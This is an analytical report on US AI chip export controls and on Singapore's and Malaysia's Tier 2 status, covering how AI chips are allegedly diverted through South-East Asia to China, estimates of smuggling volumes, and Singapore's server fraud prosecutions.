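Investors were less calm than ministers. Shares in Sunway Construction, the Malaysian builder most exposed to data centres, more than doubled in 2024, then fell 23% in the first two weeks of 2025. On 17 January, JPMorgan estimated that tighter chip restrictions could affect two-thirds of the 4 GW of data-centre capacity planned in Malaysia (Hazim, 2025, *Malaysia data centre plays face further risks, JPMorgan warns*). A day earlier, CIMB Securities had expected minimal impact on builders' existing contracts because most of their customers were multinational technology companies or large cloud operators (The Star, 2025, *Minimal impact on data centre jobs*). The two forecasts are compatible because CIMB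 was assessing contracts already signed, while JPMorgan was assessing capacity not yet built.

Malaysian industry was also divided. Wong Siew Hai, president of the Malaysian Semiconductor Industry Association, complained of conflicting requirements for GPU buyers, while the utility YTL Power said the exemptions for American cloud companies left its operations unaffected, according to Kamel (2025), in *US Imposes AI Export Curbs; Malaysia Designated As Tier 2 Nation*. YTL's reasoning would hold for data halls it leased to those companies, but any GPUs it bought for its own venture with Nvidia would have fallen under the limits on Malaysian companies.

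The brokerage TA Securities made the most optimistic calculation, in Focus Malaysia's *AI chip export limits may impact Malaysia’s data centre expansion*. It expected AI data centres worldwide to reach about 60 GW by 2027, took 7% of that, and concluded that each Tier 2 country had room for 4.2 GW, against the 504.8 MW Malaysia had at the end of 2024. But the 7% limit applied to each company separately, so Malaysia would have received 4.2 GW only if American and other Tier 1 companies owned nearly all of the 60 GW and each put its maximum share there. The rule also limited each company to 25% outside Tier 1, so at most three countries could have received the full 7% from every company.

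Malaysia's data centres kept growing, drawing 1,054 MW in March 2026, up from 485 MW a year earlier, according to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand*. The national power company, Tenaga Nasional, then had 36 data-centre projects with a combined maximum demand of 4.5 GW, and MITI was reviewing 16 new applications for very large sites, according to The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026). AMRO, a body that monitors the region's economies, projects in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) that capacity will reach 3 to 4 GW by 2029, so most of the 4 GW in JPMorgan's estimate may still be built.

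These numbers do not prove the optimists right, because BIS never enforced the caps. JPMorgan's estimate depended on restrictions taking effect, so nobody can now test it. Data centres also take a long time to build, and many of those drawing power in March 2026 were probably under way before the rule appeared. CSIS and an unnamed analyst quoted by EdgeProp both thought Trump was unlikely to reverse Biden's policy, which was the only forecast that events clearly refuted.

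The research house APEX found that several operators had paused or delayed investments in 2025 until US policy became clearer, according to Focus Malaysia's *Malaysia’s grid faces pressure as cloud giants expand presence*. Uncertainty over US tariffs was one of their reasons, so the delays are poor evidence of the chip rule's own effect. APEX called the slowdown temporary and noted that Amazon's cloud business had reaffirmed a plan to spend RM29.2 billion in Malaysia by 2038.

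### Why close partners were in Tier 2

BIS never said how Singapore or Malaysia scored on its two tests for Tier 1, so the four explanations commentators have offered are guesses.

The simplest explanation for Singapore and Malaysia's place in Tier 2 is that it was the default. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed the favoured countries and the embargoed ones, and defined the middle group as "all other destinations", so nobody had to make a case against Singapore to put it there. But someone had to choose the favoured countries, and the default doesn't explain why Singapore and Malaysia were not among them.

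The lack of a defence treaty with the United States does not fully explain why Singapore and Malaysia were left out of Tier 1. An alliance may have helped a country's chances, but it was neither necessary nor enough. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, describes Tier 1 as close intelligence partners, close NATO allies and countries with key roles in making AI hardware. But 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland, were in Tier 2, as were the Philippines and Thailand, both US treaty allies. Tier 1 included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with Washington.

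There is more evidence that diversion risk influenced the tiers. CSIS reports that American officials had flagged partners in South-East Asia and Eastern Europe as diversion risks, and suggests that Washington wanted partners whose re-export controls matched its own. Siew (2025), in *US AI chip controls could force “neutral” countries like Singapore to tighten*, written in Singapore the day after the announcement, mentions stories of people carrying Nvidia chips to China in suitcases, and a Singapore company that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had just dropped on suspicion of breaking the US ban on supplying Huawei. Siew also cites Singapore's 15% share of Nvidia's revenue in late 2023, but this is much weaker evidence because Nvidia counts revenue by where it sends the bill. The DeepSeek affair cannot have influenced the tiers, since the company released its model a week after BIS issued the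 rule.

Singapore's law is probably better evidence than the smuggling stories. Its list of controlled goods follows international agreements, and Tan confirmed that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral controls. BIS judged governments on what they had done to prevent diversion, so an American official could easily have marked Singapore down for this. The argument would be stronger if BIS had explained what the 18 Tier 1 partners had done that Singapore had not.

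The last explanation is Chinese investment, which fits Malaysia better than Singapore. Winter-Levy traces the rule to American fears that Chinese institutions were renting AI chips through foreign cloud services or using shell companies to build data centres abroad. In the United Arab Emirates, the technology company G42 had already sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed its Huawei equipment to get Nvidia chips, which showed what Washington wanted. In Malaysia, CSIS expected the operator DayOne, formerly part of GDS, to add 415 MW by 2026 and lease much of it to ByteDance. AMRO attributes Malaysia's boom partly to its appeal as neutral ground for American and Chinese investors. But Chinese investment cannot explain why Tier 2 also included Lithuania, which has been on bad terms with Beijing for years.

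The most likely explanation combines these. Both countries started in the default group. Singapore stayed there mainly because of doubts about re-exports, and Malaysia because of those doubts and the Chinese tenants in its data centres. This is an inference from the rule's criteria and what was known about each country in January 2025, and BIS has never confirmed it.

### What a quiet approach could gain

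Malaysia had more to protect than Singapore, because its planned data centres needed far more chips than the cap allowed and it was also trying to remove a 24% tariff. Singapore used few chips at home, and its larger interest was its reputation as a safe place for American companies to keep their regional headquarters and handle billing.

Companies that aligned more closely with Washington by seeking national validated status would also have had to cut their supply-chain and technology ties with China, as Ang (2025) of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore pointed out in *What Will Trump 2.0 Do?*. Tan's plan left that choice to the few local companies that might apply, so the state did not have to give up anything in its relations with Beijing. Malaysia could not limit the consequences so easily, because Chinese customers were a large part of its market. Ang advised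 governments in the region to be cautious even about adopting DeepSeek's models, in case Washington saw it as a move away from American technology while tariffs were looming. But a country that let Chinese companies get access to restricted chips could lose its own access to American technology, according to Fulcrum, a commentary site on South-East Asia.

Both governments therefore had good reasons to cooperate but went about it differently. Singapore treated compliance with US rules as the companies' responsibility and bargained in private. Malaysia talked openly about its negotiations and offered to account for the chips itself. Washington took up that offer in March, when it asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment.

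There is little sign that either approach helped to remove the caps. BIS abandoned the rule for every Tier 2 country, so governments that had said nothing gained as much as Singapore and Malaysia. American companies had fought the rule far more loudly than either government. Oracle called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Private complaints from Singapore and Malaysia may have added to BIS's worries about foreign relations, but any complaints from India, Poland or Switzerland would have done the same.

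The Trump administration then showed interest in deals between governments, according to the law firm Steptoe. The United Arab Emirates was among the first to secure more chips, as part of an agreement to build an AI campus, Mallesons' *Trump administration’s AI export shake-up* (2025) reported on 20 May. Malaysia's cooperation did not bring it similar treatment. By July the administration was drafting a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand to stop suspected smuggling to China, according to a Bloomberg report described in The Star's *Domestic data centre prospects unhindered* (2025).

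That draft did not target Singapore. In February, Singapore's prosecutors had charged three men with fraud over server shipments, which may have helped. But Malaysia was also a bigger concern for Washington because it was importing many more chips for its own data centres. Any goodwill Singapore had earned did not keep it out of the November 2026 rule, which covers both countries.

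## How chips are diverted through the region, and estimates of how many

US prosecutors and outside researchers describe a similar route for getting AI chips to China through South-East Asia. A company outside China buys servers, declares an acceptable user, takes delivery in a country where the sale needs no US licence, and sends them on to China. Each step leaves a record, but different companies or governments usually hold these records.

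### The route, step by step

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two kinds of buyer involved in chip smuggling in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in various countries. Real cloud companies buy much larger numbers directly from server makers or Nvidia and re-export some of them. Cloud companies are better cover because they can show visitors a working data centre.

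The seller is best placed to notice something wrong at this stage, because it has the order and the payment and can look the customer up in a company register. In a Florida case, the buyer was Janford Realtor, an estate agency that had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. A seller can also check whether the customer has room for its order. In the largest US case, over servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer, prosecutors allege that the South-East Asian buyer could not have stored or used the quantities it bought. But they also accuse Super Micro's co-founder and the former head of its Taiwan business of directing those orders, and a seller's checks are of little use if its own managers are involved in the scheme.

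The buyer then declares who will use the servers and where. The seller keeps this statement, and BIS does not normally see it if the sale needs no licence. Checking the statement requires a site visit, and even a visit can fail to detect diversion. A broker calling himself William arranged a US$120 million order of 2,400 H100s, which was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. But *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, counts all 2,400 as diverted.

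The Super Micro case contains the most detailed allegations about faked inspections. In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors had seen non-working dummy units, after the real servers had gone to China, and that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer. A recording from 18 December, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, allegedly captured a broker and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. An inspector who counts boxes and reads stickers would miss this. CNAS wants chip companies to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, which would be harder to fake.

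The shipment to the second country comes with an invoice, an export declaration and the carrier's papers, which customs officers and freight companies can read without finding anything wrong. In a Los Angeles case described by EconoTimes, the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and the paperwork looked valid when they left the United States because exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time.

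Shipping the chips on to China is the step that most plainly breaks US law, and smugglers disguise it. According to CNAS, Chinese sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist. Customs officers in the second country are the last people outside China with a good chance of noticing the disguise. Malaysian officers stopped two shipments of falsely declared servers in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

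Chinese customs officers have little reason to stop the servers, since selling these chips is legal in China. A Chinese importer may therefore declare accurately what an exporter in Malaysia has hidden, which makes Chinese import records useful to researchers.

BIS can intervene at any step if it has enough information. According to Epoch AI, it put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the South-East Asian buyer long before prosecutors made the case public. But BIS had only US$55 million a year to enforce export controls, while CNAS estimates that smugglers made about US$140 million from three reported cases.

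### The US prosecutions

EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five US cases, with guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. Four of the cases give quantities or values:

| Case | Goods allegedly diverted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | US$2.5 billion of servers sold to a South-East Asian company, at least US$510 million of them sent to China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
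| Greg Lui, California | More than US$300 million of servers | Arrested on 1 October 2026 on three counts |
| Hao Global, Houston | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s | Indictment unsealed in November 2025 |

Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a Taiwanese broker, has pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case. He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the country, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). AsiaOne reports that a court filing showed the plea on 9 October, while EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. Sun must testify if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence him in September 2027. Wally Liaw, the co-founder, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Steven Chang, who ran the Taiwan business,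 lives in Taiwan and remains at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

In the Super Micro case, the US$2.5 billion covers everything that went to the South-East Asian buyer. Prosecutors specifically allege that US$510 million of it reached China, in April and May 2025. They also allege that most of the buyer's servers ended up in China, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the US$2.5 billion went there. Prosecutors name the buyer only as "Company-1" in the indictment, so the largest case is evidence of diversion through South-East Asia, but not necessarily through Singapore or Malaysia.

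Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, faces charges including conspiracy to violate US export-control law. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors allege that he used false paperwork and routed shipments through third countries, and an FBI official said he had sold to the Chinese government. This may be the Los Angeles case in which the labels listed Malaysia or Singapore.

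*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds up the value of four cases with eleven defendants and describes a South-East Asian broker in each. The total appears to include only US$510 million of the US$2.5 billion in the Super Micro case. Counting the full amount would bring it to almost US$3 billion, so any total for these prosecutions depends mostly on how much of that case is included.

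In a similar case in Taiwan, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people in August over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, EconoTimes reports. The prosecutors say 74 of the servers entered China. Even when investigators know a scheme well, the number of servers bought can be far higher than the number known to have arrived.

### Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue

Much of the early suspicion of Singapore came from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's revenue from Singapore grew from US$2.3 billion in the financial year ending January 2023 to US$23.7 billion two years later, according to Fortune's *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling* (Lim, 2025). In one quarter of 2024, Singapore accounted for 22% of the company's revenue, more than any country except the United States.

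These figures are based on where Nvidia sends the bill. If an American cloud company buys servers through a Singapore office, the sale counts as Singapore revenue even if the servers ship directly from Taiwan to Texas. An Nvidia spokesperson said that many customers buy this way for products going to the United States and other Western countries, according to The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs, Singapore laws, says ministry*.

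Physical deliveries were much smaller. Lim reports that Nvidia put shipments to customers in Singapore at about 2% of its revenue for the year ending January 2025, while the Singapore minister Tan See Leng gave less than 1% for one quarter. Nvidia's total revenue that year was about US$130 billion, so 2% is around US$2.6 billion. At US$25,000 each, that would buy about 100,000 H100s, which is enough to hide a good deal of smuggling.

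The billing share is therefore poor evidence for or against diversion. It can rise without any smuggling if an American company moves its purchasing office to Singapore. And if a Malaysian shell company buys diverted servers from a reseller in California, they may never appear in Singapore's figures. An investigator would need the invoices behind the 22% and the delivery address for each one.

### The DeepSeek allegation

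The billing figures attracted attention in January 2025, when the quality of DeepSeek's new model led US officials to investigate whether the company had bought restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore and elsewhere. The Star reports that members of Congress named Singapore in a letter to Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, that urged strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China.

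DeepSeek and its parent company have said that they used Nvidia's A100 and H800 chips, acquired before the US cut off access to each. In its statement of 1 February, Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry cited Nvidia's filing, which describes shipments to Singapore as "insignificant". It also cited Nvidia's view that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. The ministry said its agencies would keep working with their US counterparts, but it reported no findings of its own. Its statement is good evidence of how Nvidia records revenue but does little to establish where DeepSeek got its chips.

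The case against Singapore was no stronger. Neither a model's quality nor a billing total shows which country the chips passed through. CNA reported that Singapore's server fraud prosecutions were connected to the DeepSeek inquiries but did not say how it knew.

In November 2026 researchers reported signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300, in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). This suggests that Chinese developers have used chips they could not legally import, but the chips need not have been smuggled, because developers can train models on Blackwells they rent in Malaysia.

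### How many chips reach China

CNAS estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result to produce a range. For each of the two kinds of buyer described above, the inputs include how many cloud companies act as fronts and how large their orders are.

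The number of front companies is probably the weakest assumption, because a successful front looks like an ordinary customer. CNAS compared its estimate with 132 listings for controlled chips that it found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, close to the estimate. But CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers could have advertised the same chips.

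Later estimates count chips in H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.3. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and projected it through 2025. Its estimate therefore has the same weaknesses as CNAS's and also depends on a guess about how fast smuggling grew.

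Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips were diverted up to the end of 2025. For the first, it counted chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains, then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and raised it to account for undiscovered cases. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles, then added an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers.

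| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | To end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sales in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

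Epoch AI's central figure would equal about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made in China.

A simplified version of the first calculation shows what drives the range. Epoch AI's list of cases totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which Super Micro accounts for 141,000 and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed for 111,000. Epoch AI treats both as uncertain. Taking three-quarters of the Super Micro figure and half of the Megaspeed figure leaves about 191,000. Epoch AI then assumes that reports are about 80% accurate and that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of all diversion:

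191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The estimate falls to 191,000 if they have found 80%, and rises to about 1.5 million if they have found 10%. Almost the whole range comes from the detection rate, which nobody knows. Epoch AI based its central value for that rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It gives the rate's range as 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note.

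The second calculation depends on the number of sellers and the volume each handles, which Epoch AI took largely from CNAS. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each moving 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Because the three estimates share some inputs, their agreement should not add much confidence. The Financial Times provided a more direct check. Citing contracts and company documents, it found that smugglers had moved US$1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, some of which may be in Super Micro servers already on its list.

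None of these estimates gives a share for South-East Asia, but Epoch AI's case list can be used to calculate a rough one. Super Micro, Megaspeed and the Singapore fraud case involving the company Aperia make up about 262,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 93%. Without Super Micro, whose buyer may have been in neither Singapore nor Malaysia, the share falls to 43%. The list covers only public allegations, and American officials and journalists have looked especially hard at this region. Chips that went through countries with less scrutiny would be missing.

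### Malaysia's imports

Malaysia imported US$6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, compared with US$4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The figures come from Taiwanese government data by way of a post on X. Notebookcheck gives the monthly totals:

- January: US$1.12 billion
- February: US$627 million
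- March: US$1.96 billion
- April: US$2.74 billion

These data are rough, as other figures for March show. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported US$1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia that month, up 366% from a year earlier, while TrendForce gives US$2.40 billion, citing the same Taiwanese agency.

The timing could be innocent, because the January 2025 rule would have capped imports from 15 May, so any company building in Malaysia had good reason to buy early. But the deadline would also have given smugglers a reason to buy early.

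The surge in imports does not on its own show that Malaysia was buying more chips than it could use, because its data centres were also expanding. They drew 569 MW more power in March 2026 than a year earlier. At roughly US$77,000 for each GB300, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate for a large cluster, US$6.45 billion would buy about 84,000 of them, which would need about 150 MW at the power density assumed earlier for a Johor campus. The same money would buy 258,000 H100s at US$25,000 each, and these would need about 360 MW. However, not all of the added power ran AI chips, and imports continued after April.

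Even if a full count showed more chips entering Malaysia than its data centres contained, that would not show that the missing chips had gone to China. They could be in warehouses, waiting for buildings or grid connections. Factories could have put them into servers for lawful export to the United States, or an importer could have entered the wrong customs code. A gap would still give inspectors a reason to ask particular importers where their chips were. Chips could also be diverted without creating a gap, because goods that only change planes in Malaysia may never appear in its import figures.

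In 2024 and 2025, China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026). Smuggling would produce this gap, because the exporter has to hide the goods and the importer does not. If the US$3.2 billion difference consisted of servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 27% of Epoch AI's central estimate for all chip smuggling into China.

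This is the best evidence yet for the size of a Malaysian route, but it has other possible explanations. Customs authorities usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. If a Malaysian factory builds a server and sells it to a Hong Kong dealer, who resells it to a buyer in Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. Data on Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong would help test the first explanation, and the servers' serial numbers would settle both.

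Researchers have found some individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs worth about US$13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source research group, had earlier traced six shipments worth US$642,060 through Vietnam and Malaysia. On the Vietnamese route, A100s came from Nvidia's Singapore branch via Taiwan, and Etron Vietnam appears in records of shipments bound for Suzhou Etron in China.

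These cases are more specific than national totals but far smaller. The C4ADS shipments are worth about 0.4% of the gap that Juniewicz found. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named openly, so it expects the true volume to be higher. More careful smugglers presumably leave chip names like "H100" off customs forms, so this method would miss their shipments.

### What Nvidia and the governments dispute

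Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion, though he was not referring to any particular country, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The claim was hard to defend even then, because Singapore had charged three men in February over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. It is harder to defend now that a defendant in the Super Micro case has pleaded guilty. Nvidia was right that its Singapore billing did not indicate diversion, but that addressed only one of the arguments that chips were being diverted. On 30 November 2026 the company announced a new compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board, according to EconoTimes.

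In February 2025, Tengku Zafrul rejected the smuggling allegations and said Malaysia's policy matched the controls of the United States, the European Union and Britain, according to WorldECR's *Malaysia denies chip smuggling claims, reaffirms export control commitments* (2025). In March, the government said it had found no evidence that the servers in Singapore's fraud case had carried advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. The March finding may still be correct, but Tengku Zafrul's broader denial has not held up, because Malaysian customs officers have since seized falsely declared servers, and by November 2026 the government said it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling, as Teoh reported.

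The newest dispute is over Blackwell chips that two Chinese companies installed at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). Chinese financing records list a GB300 rack as security for a US$14 million loan and a GB200 server at the same site, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the equipment, traced it to a Malaysian customer. It said the racks did not belong in Shanghai and could not explain how they got there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte's account and the Chinese records can both be true, since a licence for delivery to Malaysia does not stop a customer there from shipping the equipment elsewhere.

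## Singapore's law and the server fraud prosecutions

A trader who sends a restricted Nvidia server from Singapore to China may break US law without breaking Singapore's. Singapore enforces export controls agreed by groups of countries, but not those the United States has adopted alone. Its prosecutors have therefore focused on what buyers told their server suppliers. By mid-November 2026 they had charged five people and six companies in fraud and money laundering cases. None of the cases has a reported verdict.

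### Which export controls Singapore enforces

Singapore's main export-control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, covers exports, transhipment, transit, brokering and intangible transfers of technology, according to Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview*. The government bases its list of controlled goods and their technical specifications on the European Union's list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and on the munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate controls on arms and related technology. The EU list combines items from Wassenaar and three similar groups covering nuclear supplies, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, according to Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions*. Singapore also enforces United Nations sanctions.

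The US wrote its AI chip rules outside these groups, so a US restriction does not in itself make it an offence to send a chip on from Singapore. An exporter could still need a Singapore permit if a server met a specification on Singapore's own list, or if the act's catch-all provision on weapons of mass destruction applied. But none of the charges that police have described in the server cases comes under this act.

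Ministers have kept to the position they gave Parliament in February 2025. Vivian Balakrishnan also said then that Singapore would enforce multilateral controls, according to Chua's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (2025). In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked about a US indictment over AI technology diverted to China. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, replied that Washington had not approached Singapore with information about any Singaporean involvement, and that Singapore would investigate only breaches of its own laws, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026). He added that the government expects companies to take foreign controls into account and does not condone using a Singapore connection to evade them. A company does not commit an offence merely by ignoring that expectation.

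Singapore also has a diplomatic reason to avoid enforcing US rules. China has unilateral controls of its own, including on rare earths, and Singaporean companies have to cope with both countries' restrictions. If Singapore enforced US chip rules, China could ask it to enforce Chinese ones too.

### How a false answer to a seller becomes fraud

The main charge in the server cases is fraud by false representation, under section 424B of the Penal Code. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both. Shanmugam explained the offence to reporters on 3 March 2025 as making false statements to induce someone to do something they otherwise would not have done, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025).

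Prosecutors allege that the accused defrauded the company that sold the servers by lying about who would use them. Suppose a trader in Singapore tells Dell that it will run the servers itself, when it has already arranged to sell them to someone else. Dell believes the trader and ships the servers. On the prosecutors' theory, the trader has defrauded Dell even if Dell received the full price. Prosecutors need to show that the statement about the end user was false and dishonest, but not that the servers reached China, which would be much harder to prove from Singapore.

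US law still matters in these cases because it is probably the main reason a seller cares who the end user is. Without the US rule, a buyer would have less reason to lie about it.

Shanmugam initially said companies might also have defrauded Singapore's own agencies by misstating the servers' final destination in customs documents. WilmerHale accordingly described the February 2025 charges as suspected customs fraud. But the fraud charges that police have since described all concern statements to suppliers. One likely reason is that a buyer's statement that it will use the servers itself is easier to disprove than a customs form giving Malaysia as the destination, which may be literally true because the servers did go there.

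### The first charges, February and March 2025

The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off. Shanmugam said it had not come from any government and that the United States had not asked Singapore to act. On 26 February 2025 officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to Wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*.

The next day prosecutors charged three men. Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. Police said the third man, Li Ming, a Chinese national, controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors accused Li of falsely claiming that this company "would be the end user of the items", according to The Star's *Singapore arrests three in case linked to Nvidia server fraud* (2025). Police were investigating 22 individuals and companies in all.

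On 3 March Shanmugam named Dell and Supermicro as the suppliers. He said the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, but he did not know whether they had gone further or how many there were. His agencies believed the servers might contain Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. He had asked the United States for documents from the suppliers, and Malaysia for information on where the servers went next.

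Shanmugam also called the case "unrelated" to speculation about evasion of US chip controls. He told the same reporters that the servers might contain US-controlled items, so he presumably meant that Singapore had started the investigation independently.

Prosecutors added charges on 6 March. They accused Wei and Woon of assuring Supermicro that the servers would go only to the authorised recipient or end users, and amended an earlier charge to name Dell as the supplier. They also charged Li under the Computer Misuse Act with obtaining access to a bank account to make and receive transfers for Luxuriate Your Life, Chua reported.

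By then investigators had seized 42 phones and computers, and prosecutors asked the court to keep the men in custody for another eight days. Li's lawyer objected that the extension was for the investigators' convenience. The prosecutor replied that Li might collude with others or contaminate evidence, citing a close association between Li, his spouse and a nominee shareholder of a company in the case. The judge sided with the prosecution and kept all three men in custody, according to The Star's *Singapore adds charges against men suspected of server fraud*. By early May one of them was out on S$1 million bail, according to The Star's *Man allegedly linked to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* (2025).

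### The wider case of 2026

Prosecutors charged no one else for more than a year. On 2 April 2026 they accused Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, of conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) identifies the victim as the Singapore branch of a Dell company, Dell Global B.V. This probably makes the case easier to bring in Singapore, because the alleged lie was told to a seller with an office there.

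In July, prosecutors added the Taiwanese company Asus as a third alleged victim and charged companies for the first time in the investigation. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Wei, Woon and Jenny Lim conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell the suppliers that the end user would be Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech or Aperia Cloud Services (II). Prosecutors hold these three Aperia companies responsible because the three executives were allegedly speaking on their behalf.

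Li's alleged scheme is separate and smaller. Police say he told Supermicro twice in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to other companies. This would have made it look like an ordinary cloud business. He also allegedly said he was an employee of the company, which police believe he controlled.

Prosecutors added a charge of fraudulent trading under section 238(4) of the Insolvency, Restructuring and Dissolution Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly takes part in running a business for a fraudulent purpose. The offence carries up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors also accuse Li of helping someone gain unauthorised access to another company's bank account and of abetting another company's director in failing to exercise reasonable diligence.

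The money-laundering charges concern what the Aperia executives allegedly did with the proceeds. Prosecutors say Wei bought a house for about S$55 million, of which about S$38 million came from criminal conduct. They also say he received S$5.8 million in his bank accounts, including S$3.2 million in criminal proceeds. Woon and Jenny Lim each allegedly received about S$1.2 million, including about S$1 million in criminal proceeds. If these sums do not overlap, the alleged proceeds total about S$43 million. Police have barred any sale of the house and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

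| Accused | Alleged role | Charges | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering | Pleaded not guilty |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | No plea reported |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | No plea reported |
| Three Aperia companies | False end users | 8 of fraud in total | Deny the allegations |
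| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 3 others | No plea reported |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Buyer that claimed it would keep the servers | 2 of fraud | No plea reported |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi, which bought servers from Aperia | 41 of acquiring criminal proceeds | No plea reported |

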